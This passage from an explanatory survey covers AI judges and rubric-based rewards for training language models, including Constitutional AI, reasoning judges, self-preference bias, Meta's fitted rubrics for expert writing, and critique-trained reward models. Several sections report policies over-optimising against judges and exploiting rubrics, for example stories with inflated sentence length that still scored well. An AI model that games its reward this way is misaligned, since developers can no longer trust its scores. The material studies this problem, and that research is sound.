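| AI judge | A prompt, one or more outputs and general instructions | The judge picks an output or gives it a score | The instructions, and which judge to use |
| Rubric | A prompt, an output and weighted criteria | The judge marks each criterion and a program combines the marks | The criteria, or the examples used to fit them |
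| Written feedback | Outputs and critiques of them | A model learns from the critiques to score new outputs, or a hint directly changes the policy's probabilities | The critiques, and which behaviour needs correcting |

### Judges that follow written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. As *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes it, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to produce critiques and preferences. In the first of two stages, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the rewritten answer directly. In the second stage, an AI judge sees two answers and a principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices train a reward model in the usual way. Anthropic used the AI judge only for harmlessness and still relied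 on human comparisons for helpfulness.

In 2023, researchers at Google tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), mainly on summaries. People liked the summaries about as much as those from ordinary RLHF. Summaries are a favourable case, though, because the judge can check them against the source text. An AI judge can also score outputs directly during training, which removes the need for a separate reward model.

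AI judges are more consistent than a crowd of raters, but their scores still vary. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same text repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging nine grades would cut this to about 1.5 points, but it wouldn't remove a bias present in all nine, such as one toward polished machine prose.

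### Judges that write out their reasons

A reasoning reward model writes an analysis of an output before scoring it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges with 1.7 billion parameters, some fine-tuned to score outputs directly and others to reason first. The study trained policies against both kinds and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to grade the results.

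Every policy eventually earned very high scores from the judge it trained with. But the larger model's scores fell very low for policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and declined less, so reasoning reduced over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. The larger model is also an AI judge, so this experiment can't reveal any faults it shares with the small ones.

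Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce AI judges' bias towards their own outputs and could make it worse. The bias matters most when the judge and the policy come from the same family of models, because the policy already writes in a style the judge favours. Training can then strengthen that style whether or not people like it.

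### Scoring an answer with a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents rubrics as a middle ground between rewards that a program can check and preference rankings. In the simplest version, an AI judge decides separately whether an output satisfies each item, as in *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to essay scoring and feedback. Let $w_j$ be the weight of item $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the output satisfies it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the output earns:

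$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a developer writes a four-item rubric for explaining opportunity cost, and the model writes two answers. Both start by defining opportunity cost as the value of the best option you give up. One continues, "A student who studies for an hour instead of working gives up an hour's wages." The other continues, "If you buy a £10 lunch, your opportunity cost is £10. Costs can also be time or enjoyment."

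| Item | Weight | Student answer | Lunch answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the term correctly | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives an everyday example | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions costs other than money | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses fewer than 100 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The lunch answer satisfies every rubric item, but its example only repeats the price and doesn't mention any option the buyer gave up. A beginner would probably conclude that opportunity cost just means price. Training on this rubric would still favour this answer over the better one.

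A developer who notices this can require the example to name the option given up. This is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, whose single score doesn't show what to fix. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the new rubric item may also have a loophole.

Models trained with the best version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* scored up to 28% higher on HealthBench-1k, a set of health questions, than models trained on a judge's simple overall rating. Scale's announcement of the paper gives the scores as 0.3194 and 0.2489, a gain of about 0.07 out of a maximum of 1. HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, written by doctors, so the test resembles the training reward. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to satisfy explicit criteria, but weaker evidence that patients would prefer its answers. Rubrics also helped smaller judges match human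 preferences, which could make training cheaper.

### Whose criteria, and for how long

Writing good criteria takes expertise. *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025) uses expert-curated rubrics for more than 1,600 prompts. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that the quality of the reward depends partly on how finely a rubric divides its criteria and on whether those criteria reflect what the user intended. Their employer, Surge AI, sells human-made data, so it has a commercial interest in expert rubrics.

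Different users can also need different rubrics. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog lists criteria for two groups of users. One list rewards a range of examples and alternative suggestions, while the other rewards giving exactly what the user requested, with no "menu of options". Adding three alternatives to an answer would raise its score under the first list and lower it under the second. Separate rubrics make this disagreement visible, but the developer still has to work out which one applies to each user.

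A rubric also becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer satisfies a criterion, that criterion no longer affects which answers GRPO reinforces. *RARE* (2026) addresses this by replacing criteria during training. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and if all eight earn full marks on a criterion, another model writes a replacement worth the same number of marks. The judge then rescores the same answers. This keeps the reward informative, but each replacement removes part of the original rubric.

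An answer can have too many possible faults to check them all, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use a critic, a second model that identifies the faults the answer is most likely to have. The method works for both text and code, but any fault the critic does not identify goes unchecked.

Zhang et al. focus on the highest-scoring outputs in *Chasing the Tail*, because these matter most for over-optimisation but the starting model rarely writes them. They build rubrics by identifying what distinguishes very good answers from one another, and these answers can come from stronger models. They report that the rubrics substantially reduced over-optimisation.

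### Meta's attempt to reward expert writing

In September 2026, Meta announced a method for reducing fluent but low-quality machine prose, commonly called "AI slop". Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from well-written computer science papers, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to write replacements of similar length.

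The same two models also judged each pair in both orders. They preferred the AI-written section to the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The AI-written section scored higher every time with rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design.

Li and colleagues treat these verdicts as mistakes. They may well be right, but they don't report asking people to compare the originals with the replacements. An AI judge, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had also selected the papers for their writing quality. Experts in computer science aren't always expert writers, so some of the replacements could have been better than the originals.

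The standard rubrics were obviously flawed because they listed the claims, methods and results in the rest of the paper and rewarded a section for including as many as possible. The original section's author had deliberately left many of them out.

To correct this, the researchers fitted new rubrics to the expert writing. Following a prompt, a model reads the rest of the paper and writes four to six weighted criteria for the missing section. A judge marks each criterion from 0 to 10, and a program takes the weighted average and reduces it if the length is wrong. After each round, another model uses the examples with the worst results to rewrite the prompt, aiming to raise the expert section's score relative to the AI-written one's. On papers not used in the fitting, the average gap moved from 4.2 points in favour of the AI-written section to 2.76 in favour of the original. Most of the change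 came from lower scores for the AI-written sections.

The method needs no new human judgements because it assumes that the expert's version is better. But with only eight papers to learn from, it can pick up rules that have little to do with good writing. The fitted instructions require an abstract to leave out methods and to report only broad gains, not exact results. Many good abstracts contain both methods and exact results, as does Ye and Benton's.

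Two further checks suggest that the rubrics also capture something more general. The originals still scored higher on them when GPT-5.6 was the judge, and the gap was larger for well-written papers (1.39 points) than for badly written ones (0.37). However, Muse Spark 1.1 apparently sorted the papers by quality here too.

The researchers then used the fitted rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO. They repeated the experiment with passages from novels and sections of Wikipedia articles. In the table, GPT-5.6 is the judge and the human originals always score 10. The last column shows how often people preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

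| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 16 to 2 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 19 to 1 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | not tested |

The human check had only 38 judgements, all made blind by the researchers, and the paper sections they judged were written for their own papers. The trained model won 35 of the 38 comparisons, which would almost never happen by chance, so the training clearly changed the writing in a way they liked. But they never compared the trained model with the expert originals or with a stronger model, so the claim that it writes nearly as well as experts depends entirely on AI judges. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Meta's Jason Weston announced the work by claiming "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", which goes far beyond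 this evidence.

The trained models also exploited the rubrics. For paper sections, Li and colleagues fitted new rubrics after each round of training to catch the model's remaining faults. After the first round, the model scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, higher than the experts, but its score on the second set had dropped from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets reversed the drop. But the second set is also flawed, because eight of the ten models in the final comparison scored higher on it than the human originals did.

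In stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human originals averaged 17, yet the rubric score rose. The researchers then added a reward from a short program that compares features such as sentence length and punctuation with those of the human original. This brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score. A program judges such features better than a language model does, but the developer has to know which ones to measure.

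A good rubric also needs a capable judge. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the fitted rubrics itself, it scored AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human-written ones. Li and colleagues partly attribute the small improvement on Wikipedia to the judge they used in training, a larger Qwen model.

### Learning to judge from critiques

A critique can identify a flat ending or an unnecessary character, which a score of 62 out of 100 can't. Ye and Benton tested whether critiques could reduce the number of expert judgements that training needs. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. For each output, the expert wrote detailed feedback and gave a score.

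A second copy of the smaller model acted as the reward model and learned from the expert's critiques. After the policy had trained against this reward model for a while, the expert assessed some of the policy's latest outputs and the researchers updated the reward model. They tried putting the expert's advice into the reward model's prompt, usually as a rubric, and fine-tuning the reward model to reproduce the expert's full critiques.

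For comparison, they trained the policies directly on the expert's scores, using around 100,000 judgements. This raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each other method achieved, and how many times fewer expert judgements it used.

| Reward model | Stories: gain recovered | Stories: saving | Plans: gain recovered | Plans: saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
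| Untrained, with the expert's grading prompt | 8% | not given | 39% | not given |
| With a rubric based on critiques | up to 35% | about 50 times | about 35% | about 30 times |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |

With more critiques, fine-tuning recovered the full gain on stories too, but the saving fell to a factor of three. The savings could matter a lot if the expert were a person. The rubric method used about 3,000 judgements for stories, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty times as many would take 25,000 hours. Most of the 3,000 judgements were used to check for over-optimisation and choose between versions of the prompt, rather than to teach the reward model.

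For plans, rubrics did no better than the plain grading prompt, and in both experiments they helped little after the first update. Once the policy had trained against the reward model, correcting that model through its prompt became harder.

The critiques seem to matter as well as the scores. Ye and Benton trained another reward model on the same number of judgements, using only the expert's scores. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 training steps after every update, while the version trained on critiques was much more robust. Part of the difference may come from how the two models work, since the one trained on critiques writes out its reasons before scoring and the other produces a number directly. But a reward model trained only on the written feedback did as well as one that was also trained on the expert's scores.

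The main weakness is that the expert is a language model, Claude, which also scores the final result. Recovering 100% of the gain means that the method raises Claude's scores as much as training directly on them would. If Claude overrates machine-written stories, the method will learn that bias too. The researchers acknowledge that real experts' preferences are more complicated. They also ran each method only once or twice.

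### Feedback at the point of the mistake

Written feedback can also correct one specific mistake. Cursor used it this way to train Composer 2.5, the successor to the coding agent described earlier. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end gives little indication of which step went wrong, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes adding feedback at the step where the model made a mistake. Suppose Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor inserts a hint just before that step, such as a reminder of the available tools, and recalculates the model's token probabilities. The model with the hint is the teacher, and training moves the probabilities of the student, which is the same model without the hint, towards the teacher's for that turn only.

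For example, the student might give the missing tool a probability of 60% and the right tool 30%. With the reminder, the same model might give them 2% and 95%. After enough of this training, the model should choose the right tool without a reminder. The hint adds to the ordinary reward for the whole session instead of replacing it.

Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication. A hint to use descriptive names could make a name like `x2` less likely in the same way. Unlike a rubric score, the hint affects the exact place where the bad name appears.

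The method can only teach behaviour that the model can already produce when given a hint. It also depends on a person or another model to spot the mistake and write the right correction. A wrong hint would train the wrong behaviour just as precisely. Cursor says Composer 2.5 communicates better than its predecessor, but it also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It published no separate results for the text feedback, so outsiders can't tell how much the hints contributed.
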